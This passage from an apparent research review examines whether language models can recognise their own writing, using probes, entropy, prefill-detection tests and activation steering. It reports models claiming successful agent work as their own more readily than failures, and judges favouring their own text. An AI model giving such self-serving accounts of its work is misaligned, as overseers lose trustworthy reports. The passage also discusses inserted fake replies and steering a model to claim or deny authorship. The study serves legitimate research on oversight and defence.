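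The harder objection is that Arena ratings measure what people like. Two models with equal ratings may each prefer their own way of writing, and both would then score above 50% by claiming the text they like better. When Panickssery and colleagues had two models judge each other's summaries against their own, the models' average preferences for their own added up to more than 1, so on some pairs both models preferred their own. Above-chance accuracy at equal ratings therefore shows that the models use something besides quality as people see it, but not that they recognise their style as theirs. The researchers also did not control for length or correctness, either of which could affect the choice between two equally rated authors.

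Studies of self-preference face a similar problem, and their controls could be adapted. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a judge gives its own answer with an independent estimate of the answer's quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) looks at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. It compares how often the judge favours that answer with how often it favours a similarly poor answer by a model of about the same ability. If the judge were asked which answer it wrote instead of which is better, this comparison would test recognition, and the judge could not pass by using the quality heuristic.

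### Is the prompt at fault?

Question format clearly affects some models' scores. When the texts moved from the user's message to the assistant's turn, Claude Sonnet 4.5's fitted accuracy on pairs of equally rated texts rose from 54% to 69%, though the steeper slope in the first fit accounts for part of the difference. A researcher who used only the first format would have concluded that Sonnet barely recognises its own text. Qwen 3.0 80B's accuracy fell from 78% to 72% with the same change.

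The gain from showing two texts is more ambiguous, because the second text adds evidence as well as changing the question. A rough calculation suggests that the extra evidence does not explain the whole gain. An unbiased judge with a balanced score of 54.0% on single texts should be right in about 56% of pairs if it judges each text separately, but the measured average at equal rating was 59.9%. The single-text question may have lowered scores by leading models to apply too strict or too lax a criterion. But seeing two texts side by side may also reveal differences that a model cannot see in either one alone, in which case the single text gave it too little evidence.

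Most single-text scores were close to chance even though the prompt told the models what share of the texts was their own. No prompt in these studies warned them that the better text might not be theirs. If models know something about their own style but rely on quality instead, such a warning might lead them to use that knowledge. If they can only judge quality, the warning should push their scores towards 50%. Examples can teach them more than a warning could. When the researchers fine-tuned three models on labelled texts, accuracy generally rose even in formats the models had not been trained on.

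Comparing two texts can even lower accuracy. GPT-4.1's fitted accuracy at equal rating was 60% with single texts and 53% with pairs. A judge that used only its knowledge of its own style should do at least as well with pairs, because they contain more evidence. Seeing two answers to the same request may lead the model to judge which is better and give that answer to a question about authorship.

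## What internal states and uncertainty reveal about authorship

A model's answer about authorship reflects its assessment of the text's quality, a tendency to say "yes" and associations with famous names, as well as any ability to recognise its own style. Researchers can avoid this mixture by giving the model a text without asking who wrote it, then examining the activations and next-token probabilities it computes while processing the text. The model's answers also come from these numbers, so if the numbers contained no trace of authorship, rewording the question could not help.

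### A probe for own-versus-human summaries

*LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) looked for such a trace in four small open-weight models: Ministral-3-8B and three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each model summarised the same 8,192 BBC news articles in one or two sentences, and the BBC's own summaries served as the human texts. The human summaries averaged about 26 tokens, and texts this short leave a writer few choices.

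They built a separate probe for each model:

1. The model that had written the AI summaries read both kinds, and the researchers recorded its activations at one layer near the middle of the network.
2. They averaged the activations over the text. If a(xᵢ) is the list of activations at token i of n, the average is r = (1/n) · Σᵢ a(xᵢ), which has the same length for every summary.
3. On 80% of the summaries they fitted a linear discriminant. This method chooses weights w so that the score w · r differs as much as possible between the two groups, relative to the variation within each group. They tested it on the other 20%.

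As a baseline, they ranked the summaries by the same model's perplexity, expecting the model's own summaries to have lower perplexity. They ran both methods with the article and instructions before the summary, and again with the summary alone. The table gives the AUC.

| Model | Probe, with article | Perplexity, with article | Probe, summary alone | Perplexity, summary alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
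| Ministral-3-8B | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.323 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.479 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.475 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.998 | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.523 |

The probe works almost as well without the article, but perplexity is useless without it, probably because a summary consists mostly of facts. A sentence that names a minister, a town and a sum of money has low perplexity when the model has the article and high perplexity when it doesn't, whoever wrote the sentence. Without the article, perplexity mainly measures how unusual the news is. People who paste an essay into a chat often leave out the prompt that produced it, so the model lacks context there too.

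Ministral's score of 0.323 means that it usually predicted the BBC's summaries better than its own. Ardoin and colleagues suspect that Ministral's training data included some of the BBC material.

The probe's accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point when the researchers lowercased the text, removed punctuation and kept only pairs of nearly equal length, so its success doesn't come from simple cues like these. Probes for Llama-3.1-8B trained on one kind of news, such as entertainment, also worked on the others, with an AUC of about 0.995 or more in every combination.

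### Why low perplexity does not identify an author

Even with the original prompt in place, a model's own text need not be the text that surprises it least. Suppose that at certain points only two words are possible, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the second a probability of 0.2. The surprise of a word with probability p is −log₂ p bits, which is 0.32 bits for the first word and 2.32 bits for the second. When the model writes, it uses the first word 80% of the time, so its own text averages

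0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits.

An author who always uses the first word averages only 0.32 bits of surprise. Perplexity is 2 raised to an author's average, so it ranks the authors in the same order.

| Author | Average surprise | Perplexity | Surprise minus 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the first word | 0.32 bits | 1.25 | −0.40 |
| The model itself | 0.72 bits | 1.65 | 0 |
| Uses each word half the time | 1.32 bits | 2.50 | +0.60 |
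| Always uses the second word | 2.32 bits | 5.00 | +1.60 |

If a judge identified its own writing by choosing the text with the lower perplexity, it would choose the first author's text over its own, because this rule favours the most predictable writer. The rule worked with the BBC articles because people are less predictable than models, but it could easily fail when the other writer is also a model.

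The last column suggests that comparing actual surprise with expected surprise would be a better rule. Before each word, the model's probabilities determine how surprising the next word should be on average. This expected surprise, called entropy, is 0.72 bits here. On text the model wrote, actual and expected surprise should agree. Over 100 independent choices of this kind, the model's own average would typically differ from 0.72 by about 0.08 bits, so the first author's gap of 0.40 would be easy to see.

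Agreement still doesn't prove authorship. Another author who used the second word a fifth of the time, but in different places, would also average 0.72 bits. The average also depends on the sampling settings. Ardoin and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0.7, which in this example would raise the share of the first word from 80% to about 88% and lower the average surprise of the model's own text to 0.56 bits. A model applying the rule would have to allow for the temperature, which generally isn't available to it.

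### Its own text, or AI text in general?

The probes separate a model's summaries from those of BBC journalists, which any good detector of AI text could also do. To test how specific the probes were, Ardoin and colleagues kept each probe and the model supplying its activations fixed, but replaced the AI summaries with another model's. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B was 98.0% accurate at telling Llama's own summaries from human ones, and 98.7% accurate with Ministral's. The probes for the two smaller Llama models also did slightly better with Ministral's summaries than with their own models'. If the probes had detected something unique to each Llama model, they should have classified Ministral's summaries as human.

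The probe for Ministral was more selective, with its accuracy falling from 99.9% to between 77% and 81% on the Llama models' summaries. Ardoin and colleagues interpret the overall results as evidence that the probes capture model-specific traces that other models only partly share. That may be true of the Ministral probe, but Ministral also wrote the longest summaries, averaging 44 tokens, so its probe may have learned to rely on a more obvious contrast with the BBC's. The Llama probes are better described as detectors of AI text.

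In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied this general signal on a larger scale. They fitted a logistic regression to Llama-3-8B's activations at the last token of each text, one for every layer, and averaged the scores. Their 16 test sets covered several subjects, languages, writing tasks and source models. AUC ranged from 0.896, for texts in which a model had changed only the style, to 1.000.

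In the four sets that each contained text from a different source model, the probes' AUC was 0.993 for GPT-4, 0.995 for a Llama model, 0.993 for Mistral and 0.971 for Cohere. Llama-3-8B's activations therefore mark GPT-4's writing as AI text about as clearly as they mark text from a related Llama model. The probes also worked well in conditions absent from their training, with average AUCs between 0.81 and 0.99, and came close to their best performance with only 10 to 100 labelled texts. A detector that used only the probability of the text had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.89 on the same 16 sets.

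Quaremba and colleagues call the property their probes measure "machineness". Human texts scored higher the more heavily an AI had edited them, so the property comes in degrees. They also found that activations for AI text vary along fewer directions than those for human text, which may be why a simple weighted sum can separate the two. None of these findings requires Llama-3-8B to represent which model it is.

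Zhou and colleagues asked the harder question of whether activations distinguish a model's own text from another model's. For the three small models in their yes-or-no test, they took the final layer's activations at the last token. From labelled examples, they computed the 64 main directions of these activations for the model's own texts and another 64 for the other author's. They then attributed each new text to the author whose directions captured more of its activations. The table shows how often this attribution was correct.

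| Model reading | Own or human | Own or ChatGPT | Own or Qwen | Own or Llama | Own or DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5% | 94.3% | – | 65.7% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 76.1% | 63.5% | – | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 98.3% | 95.0% | 86.3% | 72.5% | – |

The method distinguishes Qwen's text from human writing almost perfectly but from Llama's only weakly, so a study that compared Qwen only with people would greatly overstate how well its activations identify its own text. Still, all the figures are above the 50% that guessing would give, and well above the 39% that Qwen's stated answers averaged.

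Some of this accuracy may reflect a general distinction between a model's own writing and other writing. Zhou and colleagues report that directions learned from a model's own texts and ChatGPT's also helped to separate its texts from those of models not used in training. This result would be expected if the activations contain a general marker of the model's own writing, but also if those other models wrote more like ChatGPT than like the model being tested.

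### A probe is a trained classifier

A probe learns from labels, so it can separate two authors even if the model has learned nothing about either. Because the model computes its activations from the words in the text, a probe on averaged activations may do little more than Sun and colleagues' word-counting classifier.

Ardoin and colleagues' comparison of layers shows that their task needs little processing. For Llama-3.1-8B reading summaries alone, the first of the 32 layers had the lowest AUC, but it was only 0.018 below the best. At that depth the activations still mostly reflect individual tokens, so their average is close to a word count. A signal that is nearly complete at the first layer is more likely to be a property of the text, although Ardoin and colleagues conclude that signals of self-recognition run through the whole network.

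Quaremba and colleagues' results are harder to explain by word counts. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify the text directly, and their probes clearly beat it on the hardest tasks. For human passages that an AI had extended, for example, the probes had an AUC of 0.942 and RoBERTa had 0.754. Llama-3-8B evidently turns text into a form that makes AI writing easier to detect, but these results still concern AI text in general.

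A better control for self-recognition would keep the texts the same and change the model that reads them. If a probe on Qwen's activations separates Qwen's texts from Llama's, researchers could then train the same kind of probe on the activations of a third model of similar ability as it reads the same texts. The comparison would suggest that Qwen's activations contain information about authorship that the third model's lack only if the probe on Qwen were more accurate. The probe results above don't include this comparison.

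Even if a probe can accurately detect authorship from some of a model's activations, the model's answer about whether it wrote a text may depend on entirely different ones.

### Less uncertainty after its own text

Next-token probabilities avoid part of this problem, because they are the model's own output and nobody has to train a probe to read them. *From Simulation to Enaction* measured entropy while models read various texts. If pᵥ is the probability of token v, the entropy is

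H = −Σᵥ pᵥ · ln pᵥ,

which is zero when the model is certain of the next token. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits.

Five post-trained models with 27 to 72 billion parameters (from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families) answered the same 20 questions, such as "What causes earthquakes?". Each model then read all five sets of answers, presented as the assistant's replies. Each model's average entropy was lowest on its own answers.

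Unlike the probe studies, this design tested each model on the other models' answers as well as its own. Each of the five models had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers were just the most predictable, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on those. If each model's lowest entropy had fallen on one of the five sets at random, the chance of all five matching their own sets would be 1 in 3,125.

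The gap grew with each step in model size, from essentially zero among models with about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in the 70-billion class. The result for the smallest models contradicts the study's abstract, which states that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text "across model families and size classes". Some of the larger contrasts also can't be attributed to authorship alone. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages, but the two also differ in format and kind of text.

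Post-training seems to create the gap. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B had about the same entropy on the post-trained Llama's answers as on other models' answers. But the base model had not written any of those answers, which weakens the evidence. A second experiment addressed this problem using OLMo-3 32B, whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Each version read its own texts and those by the five other models.

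| Stage of training | Entropy on its own text compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Base model | No clear gap |
| Imitation of example dialogues | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher elsewhere |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | Lower in every format |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Lower in every format, by a wider margin |

The gap appeared before the last stage of training, the only one in which OLMo learned from text it wrote during that stage. Models can therefore start to process their own text differently without training on it. The researchers say they can't fully explain this, but they suggest that post-training makes a model more confident during the assistant's turn, so its own words are less surprising to it, which makes it more confident about the next ones.

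They tested the last link in that chain by giving Llama a fixed beginning of a text, adding one more token and measuring how the entropy changed. They repeated this with tokens that ranged from the most probable to quite unlikely ones. With S for the surprise of the added token, H for the entropy before it and ΔH for the change, the results roughly followed a straight line:

ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β.

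The slope a was positive and similar in all conditions, so a token that was more surprising than expected left the model less certain of what came next. The constant β was close to zero for web text but strongly negative in chat format, where entropy fell even after a token that was as surprising as expected. On a model's own text, the surprise S equals the entropy H on average, as in the example with two words. Text from another source contains more unexpected tokens, which repeatedly raise the entropy again.

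This mechanism could produce much of the gap without the model representing authorship. The model would only need to keep track of how well the text matches its predictions, and another author's text that matched them equally well would have the same effect. When the researchers kept Llama and the chat format the same but replaced the assistant's turns with replies by a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the directions in which Llama's activations tracked surprise and entropy changed almost entirely. This hints that something more than the match is involved, but Qwen's replies were probably also worse, and the study did not repeat this control with a stronger author.

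The same study found information in Llama's activations that a probe could read but the model hardly used. The activations contain an orderly representation of the model's own entropy. When the researchers pushed the activations along this representation, over a range that should have changed the entropy by 0.93 nats, it changed by 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 in web text. Pushing them along the representation of surprise changed the entropy by roughly the expected amount. Both quantities are easy to decode, so only an intervention can show which one affects the output.

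### Words placed in a model's mouth

A model can also disown text attributed to it earlier in the same conversation. With some models, developers and users can write the beginning of the assistant's reply, which the model then continues. This is called prefilling. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used it to study Claude models at Anthropic, their developer. He showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind and prefilled the reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that. Claude Opus 4.1 typically said it had been an accident.

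The model could reach this verdict by rereading the conversation and judging that "bread" makes no sense there. It could also compare "bread" with its earlier activations, which reflect what it was about to say. To test which it does, Lindsey added the pattern of activations that represents "bread" at the sentence before the forced word, without changing the text of the conversation. Across 50 combinations of sentence and word, Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often, and sometimes it invented a reason for having thought of bread.

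Two controls support the second account. Adding the pattern for a different, randomly chosen word did not have the same effect, and neither did adding the pattern for "bread" during the follow-up question, after the forced reply. The effect depended on whether the earlier activations matched the word. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed it most strongly, and many other Claude models showed it to a lesser degree. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable, and he used only one or a few wordings per experiment.

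*From Simulation to Enaction*, which Lindsey co-wrote, found a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers told the model that half of its replies would begin with words that weren't its own. They then asked it to "think of a food" and explain its choice, started the reply with "Haggis is", and had it say whether that opening was prefilled. In five subject areas where it reliably detected such openings, its probability of answering "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced the stored numbers through which later tokens draw on the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight areas tested, the reverse swap made the model more likely to answer "prefilled" about replies it had written freely.

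They also split the effect of the swap into a part that lay along the representations of surprise and entropy and a part that did not. The first part left the verdict unchanged and the second reproduced the whole effect. So in this task, Llama's spoken verdict does not use the signal that lowers its uncertainty on its own text. (Whether verdicts on pasted texts follow perplexity needs separate tests.)

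These findings are about the model's intentions more than its style. The model compares a reply with what the request led it to expect, so it can't make this comparison when a student's essay is pasted into a new conversation without the request. Perplexity fails on a summary without its article for the same reason.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often newer models notice inserted text. The researchers asked models harmless either-or questions, such as whether they prefer indie games or blockbusters, and kept only those that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. Afterwards, they asked the model whether any of the assistant's text had come from someone else.

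Claude Opus 4.5 noticed between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never raised a false alarm. Its balanced accuracy was only 55% to 68%, partly because its criterion was strict. With the most helpful prompting, it noticed 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Unless false alarms also rose, its answers to the first question left out most of what it could detect. Only four of the eight models tested noticed insertions at a rate better than chance.

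Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference without reporting anything odd. It did this in 28% of cases when the insertion was an entire earlier turn, and it reported the insertion but still went along with it in only 4%. Across all models, noticing and returning were almost uncorrelated (0.08). A model with a stable preference for indie games may just state it again, so returning isn't necessarily a sign of recognition. Further tests support this reading, since a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether models returned to their usual preference, while a mismatch in style mainly affected whether they called the text foreign.

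The same question gave much less consistent results on longer records of AI agents at work. In programming tasks, Gemini and GPT-5.2 claimed successful work as their own more readily than failures, which resembles the habit of claiming the better text. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Opus 4.5 did well on the programming records but close to chance on ordinary chats. Its answers depended partly on hidden tags, unrelated to style, that the testing software had added to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a reason for its verdict, and its answers changed substantially once Wang and colleagues removed them.

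## Interventions that change what a model claims to have written

Deleting hidden tags from the text changed Opus 4.5's verdicts. Researchers who have a model's weights can also leave the text alone and change the activations, which tests whether a signal inside the model affects its answer. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, did this early on with one small model. They found a pattern of activations that could make Llama claim or deny almost any text. (This is Nina Panickssery. Arjun Panickssery led the study in which GPT-4 judged news summaries.)

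### What Llama recognised without help

Before intervening, the researchers measured how well Llama recognised its own writing. They had it summarise news articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSUM, answer requests from the Dolly collection about Wikipedia articles, and continue passages from sources such as Reddit and the EU AI Act. Each set had 1,000 texts or slightly more. People had written their own version of every text, and other models had written versions of some. When the researchers asked Llama about authorship, they also showed it the original article or passage and the instructions given to the writer.

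When Llama was shown two texts, it picked its own over the human one more often than chance in all four datasets. In three of them, it also did better than chance against other models. But its news summaries were typically 1.5 times as long as the human ones, and it tended to claim the longer text. After Ackerman and Panickssery cut all texts to the same length, Llama lost most or all of its ability to tell its own text from other models', except for text from its base version, which was sometimes degenerate. It could still tell its text from human text, though usually less well. Its accuracy against human text rose only on Dolly, where the human answers had been longer and its tendency to claim the longer text had led to errors.

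This control may remove a flaw in the test, or it may remove some real self-knowledge. The base version also used length to judge the news summaries, but it wrongly took the longer text to be someone else's. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the chat version had learned in post-training that it writes at length. The Dolly result fits this, because a model that has learned only how it usually writes will misjudge texts in which it departs from that habit. However, a simple preference for longer answers would produce the same results, and Barkhordar and Thapa's judges also tended to claim the longer program as their own.

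Llama then received one text at a time. The score, which is similar to an AUC, is the percentage of comparisons in which Llama gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after a human one.

| Texts | Chat version | Base version | Chat version, without article or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 57.2% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| XSUM summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% | 40.6% |
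| Dolly answers | 52.3% | 49.5% | 52.2% |
| Continuations | 65.8% | 48.5% | 65.6% |
| Answers to Quora questions | – | – | 62.3% |

The chat version scored slightly above chance on every set except Dolly. If its scores are treated as AUCs, they correspond to a d′ between 0.08 and 0.58, compared with 1.64 for the hypothetical informed judges.

The test in the last column, which gives the model no context, is the closest to a teacher pasting in an essay. Without the article, Llama could no longer recognise its short summaries, and it did significantly worse than chance on the single-sentence XSUM summaries. It still did well above chance on the continuations and Quora answers, which ran to about 400 tokens. So the longer texts gave it a cue it could use without knowing the prompt.

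Llama apparently did not use perplexity as that cue. In pairs of continuations, its own text had lower perplexity than the human text 99% of the time, so a judge that always claimed the text with lower perplexity would have been almost perfect. Yet the correlation between relative perplexity and Llama's choices never exceeded 0.16 in any comparison, and that value had the wrong sign, since Llama was slightly more likely to claim its text when the text's relative perplexity was higher. Against some models the rule would have failed, because Llama's CNN/DailyMail summaries had lower perplexity than those by the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in only 46% of pairs.

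Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat version most likely recognises its own writing because it gained experience of that writing in post-training. Their main evidence is that the base version fails, but one would expect the same failure from a model that has never learned to answer questions, whatever it knows about style. They ruled out one alternative explanation, that the base version's own writing is too varied to recognise, by showing that it could barely tell the chat version's text from human text. But post-training teaches a model more than familiarity with its own text. OLMo's first stage of post-training in *From Simulation to Enaction* suggests that learning how an assistant is supposed to sound might be enough for recognition.

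### A direction built from correct answers

Since the length control had left Llama with little ability to recognise its text among other models', Ackerman and Panickssery built their intervention from its own and human texts only:

1. They collected 734 pairs of texts, one by Llama and one by a person, that Llama had judged correctly and with high confidence.
2. They asked about each text again, this time with two lettered options such as "Me" and "Someone else". They varied the wording and balanced which letter meant which. Llama was right about 68% of the time, and they kept the 290 pairs in which it judged both texts correctly.
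3. At each layer, they averaged the activations near the end of the prompt for Llama's texts, did the same for the human texts, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, v, is a direction: a list of numbers as long as an activation, which can be added to one.
4. They built a second direction, n, from simple prompts that made the model output "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", or words such as "I" or "He". They then removed the part of v that lay along n.

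With n scaled to length 1, the last step is

v′ = v − (v · n) n.

This should leave a direction that does more than favour certain answer words. The tuned lens, a tool that translates activations into words, linked one end of the direction to "my", "I" and "match" and the other end to "their", "different" and "other".

However, the second step makes v′ hard to interpret. In all 290 pairs, Llama was about to claim its own text and deny the human one. Suppose that reading its own text adds a vector s to the model's activations, and deciding to claim a text adds a vector d. The average difference is then s + d, and no analysis of these pairs could separate s from d.

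Ackerman and Panickssery built their direction using only Llama's correct answers, so it may represent knowledge of authorship, the decision to claim authorship, or both. Llama's mistakes could have separated the two. The difference between its own texts that it denied writing and human texts that it denied writing would isolate knowledge of authorship, because the decision is the same in both groups. The difference between human texts that it claimed and human texts that it denied would isolate the decision, because the authorship is the same.

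### Pushing the answer either way

To steer the model, they added a multiple of the direction to the activations at one layer while Llama was answering:

a′ = a + m · v′.

Adding the direction at layers 14 to 16, roughly the middle of the network, with multipliers between 3 and 6 made Llama claim essentially every text, whoever had written it. Subtracting the direction made it deny every text. The direction also changed Llama's answers to open questions. Llama attributed a newspaper article about election lawsuits to a journalist, but with the direction added it replied, "I think that I wrote this!" In other trials it claimed to be Optimus Prime, a robot made by Tesla, or denied being Llama, so the direction affects claims about identity as well as authorship.

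A direction that made the model agree with anything would also produce claims of authorship, so Ackerman and Panickssery tested theirs on an unrelated yes-or-no task, recognising people's names. Adding the direction at layer 16 had no effect on this task, and subtracting it had a modest effect at high strengths. They suggest that the negative end of the direction represents "not self", which overlaps with denial in general. The direction still had some unwanted effects. In a question about Roman numerals, adding it switched Llama from the right answer to the wrong one because the wrong one was labelled "A".

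These interventions don't make the model better at telling who wrote a text. Signal detection theory explains why, if an intervention adds the same amount to every text's score. In the invented example below, the judge initially claims to have written 60% of its own texts and 40% of texts by others.

| Intervention | Own texts claimed | Others' texts claimed | Balanced score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
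| None | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.64 |
| Push every text towards "mine" | 98.8% | 96.0% | 51.4% | 0.64 |
| Push every text towards "not mine" | 4.0% | 1.2% | 51.4% | 0.64 |
| Bring out a hidden signal | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.96 |

Steering moves the scores by two standard deviations. It changes the model's criterion for claiming a text but not the order of the texts, so the balanced score falls towards 50% whichever way the model is steered. To reveal knowledge of authorship, an intervention would have to move the scores of Llama's texts and human texts apart.

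Steering also doesn't show that the model uses the direction in normal operation, because a large enough push may affect the answer by a route the model would not otherwise take. Removing the direction is a better test. Ackerman and Panickssery did this at layer 16 by subtracting each activation's component along it:

a′ = a − (a · v′) v′,

where v′ has length 1. The share of texts that Llama claimed dropped from about 50% to under 30% on three sets of texts. The removal did not affect the unrelated tasks or the base version's answers. Llama does seem to need this direction for many of its claims.

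But the claims fell whether or not Llama had written the text, as they would under a stricter criterion for claiming authorship. If the direction carried most of the model's information about authorship, removing it should also have brought the claim rates for Llama's own texts and human texts closer together. Comparing the AUC before and after the removal would show how much of that information was lost.

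Some evidence connects the direction to the texts themselves. Llama's activations lay slightly further along the direction when it read its own texts than when it read human ones. The further along they lay, the more likely Llama was to claim the text, but the correlations were only 0.11 to 0.14 in absolute value, which explains at most 2% of the variation in its answers. The base version's activations showed the same difference between the two kinds of text but no such link to its answers.

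The passages that best matched the direction were cheerful and supportive, such as advice on regaining control of one's life, while those that matched its opposite were rude, irritable or full of jargon. Developers train assistants to write in the first style and avoid the second. Most other assistants, or a friendly person, could also write passages of the first kind. Any information about style that the direction contains is therefore probably about how assistants write in general, with little that is specific to Llama.

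Ackerman and Panickssery also built a separate direction from each set of texts. The directions from the three sets of summaries and short answers were very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.90 (1 means identical), but each had a similarity of only about 0.5 to the direction from the continuations. If a direction represented only the decision to claim authorship, it should be much the same for every set of texts, so it probably also represents something about the texts or the task. The prompts also differed, which could account for part of the lower similarity.

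Llama's activations responded most to the style of the text in layers 4 to 6, even when no question followed. The same was true of the base version. The link with the answer grew sharply between layers 14 and 16, but only in the chat version and only when the prompt marked whose turn it was to speak. Removing the direction after layer 16 had no effect. Ackerman and Panickssery interpret these results as a sign that an impression of the text turns into a decision. If they are right, the direction that works so well at layer 16 mostly represents the decision, and the information used to make it comes from elsewhere.

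### Marking the text instead of the answer

In the experiments described so far, the intervention acted on the activations from which the model produces its answer. Ackerman and Panickssery also tried adding the direction in every layer but only at the tokens of the text being judged, not at the position where the model answers. They call this "colouring" the text. Llama claimed more often to have written a text when they added the direction, and denied it more often when they subtracted the direction.

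When Llama saw two texts and had to reply "1" or "2", colouring one of them could also change its choice. Neither number asserts authorship, so a simple bias towards words that do can't explain the effect. The model must have used information stored at the tokens of one text to pick that text.

But this shows only how the model responds to a strong marker that someone else has added. To see how much it relies on its own marker, Ackerman and Panickssery removed the direction from the text's tokens. If the removal had no systematic effect, the probability of the right answer should drop in about half of trials. With single texts, it dropped in 55.6% of trials on the continuations and 58.1% on the Quora answers. With pairs, it dropped in 52.9% on the continuations, which could be chance, and 55.9% on the Quora answers. So Llama ordinarily gets little help from this direction while reading. Ackerman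 and Panickssery had not expected Llama to need it, since a few hundred short texts can't capture everything that distinguishes a writer.

One proposed use of the direction is as a warning system. Its activity while the model reads a text would indicate whether the model takes the words to be its own. Another is to stop users from inserting fake earlier replies into a conversation, by subtracting the direction from whatever the user supplies. This defence might work with any direction that controls claims of authorship, but the warning system needs one that tracks real authorship, and correlations of 0.11 to 0.14 are a poor basis for it.

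The experiment with forced openings in *From Simulation to Enaction* gives stronger evidence about how a model reaches its verdict than Ackerman and Panickssery's interventions do. Swapping the stored request changed the information the verdict depended on, while their interventions change a summary of the verdict, or something close to it.

### An edit that depends on a classifier

Zhou and colleagues also object that steering doesn't improve recognition, and they try to make the answers more accurate. They argue that models fail on single texts, partly because they misread Ackerman and Panickssery's results. The scores they cite, of at most 50.3%, are from the base version, while the chat version beat chance on three of the four sets. Their own tests provide separate evidence, since the three small models they tested failed on answers to questions about subjects such as medicine, finance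 and law.

They argue that these models distinguish their own texts internally but fail to express it. Some of the evidence comes from plots of Qwen3-8B's final-layer activations for 400 texts each by Qwen, ChatGPT and people. When Qwen read only the texts, the three groups were fairly distinct. When the question about authorship followed the texts, Qwen's own stood further apart from the rest, while ChatGPT's and the human texts became harder to separate. This suggests that the question makes the model sort texts into its own and everyone else's. The evidence is weak, though, because the plotting method reduces thousands of dimensions to two and can exaggerate gaps, and the final layer also reflects the answer the model is about to give.

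Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to the step from activations to probabilities, which they believe loses information. They found that the next-token probabilities for different authors' texts became much more alike once the question followed the text. That would happen in any case, because after a yes-or-no question nearly all the probability goes to a few possible answers. The step itself need not lose much, since it turns a few thousand numbers into more than a hundred thousand probabilities, from which one could normally recover the activation almost exactly. Much more information is lost when the answer is a choice between two tokens. If h is the final activation and w_yes and w_no are the two tokens' output weights, the choice depends on a single weighted sum, (w_yes − w_no) · h, plus a constant, so information that doesn't change this sum can't affect the answer.

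Their remedy has two steps. First, they attribute the text using each author's main directions, which come from labelled examples. They then push the final activation towards the answer token that matches this attribution. If the method decides that the model wrote the text, the edit is

h′ = h + α · w_yes / ‖w_yes‖,

and otherwise it uses the weights for "no". The table gives the average accuracy for each model across four kinds of competing author.

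| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.40% | 83.25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.68% | 66.19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 48.79% | 88.01% |

These gains are large, but they come from the attribution in the first step. The edit raises the score of "yes" relative to "no" by

α (‖w_yes‖ − ‖w_no‖ cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the two lists of weights. A large enough α outweighs whatever preference the model had, and Zhou and colleagues set α to 100. They report that accuracy hardly changed at higher values, as one would expect if the answers already followed the attribution. At that point the model only pronounces the result. If someone reversed every attribution, Qwen would be right 16.75% of the time, and the same edit could make it announce its authorship with "tea" and everyone else's with "coffee".

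So the method is in effect a trained classifier that takes the language model's activations as input and gives its answer through the model's output. Much of its accuracy comes from the labels. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their attribution rule with a simpler one, which compares a new text with the average activation for each author, Qwen's accuracy was still 80.43%. Like the probe results on other models, these results are evidence that the activations contain information about authorship, but not that the edit has given the model access to it, because the model's own judgement no longer affects the answer.

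A fairer test would apply one fixed rule to every text without giving the model the right answer. For example, instead of adding the same amount to every activation, researchers could measure how far each activation's component along Ackerman and Panickssery's direction is from the average, and amplify that difference. If the component carried information about authorship that the rest of the network was obscuring, the model would get better at separating its own texts from others, and the AUC would rise. If it carried only the model's decision, the model would become more confident in the judgements it already made, right or wrong.

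The averages hide information about authorship in some of Qwen's original answers. In the comparison with texts by Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen tended to give the opposite of the correct answer and was right 31.88% of the time. If all its replies were a clear yes or no, swapping "yes" and "no" would have made it right 68.12% of the time, slightly better than the 65.74% it reached with the edit.

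## Why an encoded signal can fail to reach the answer

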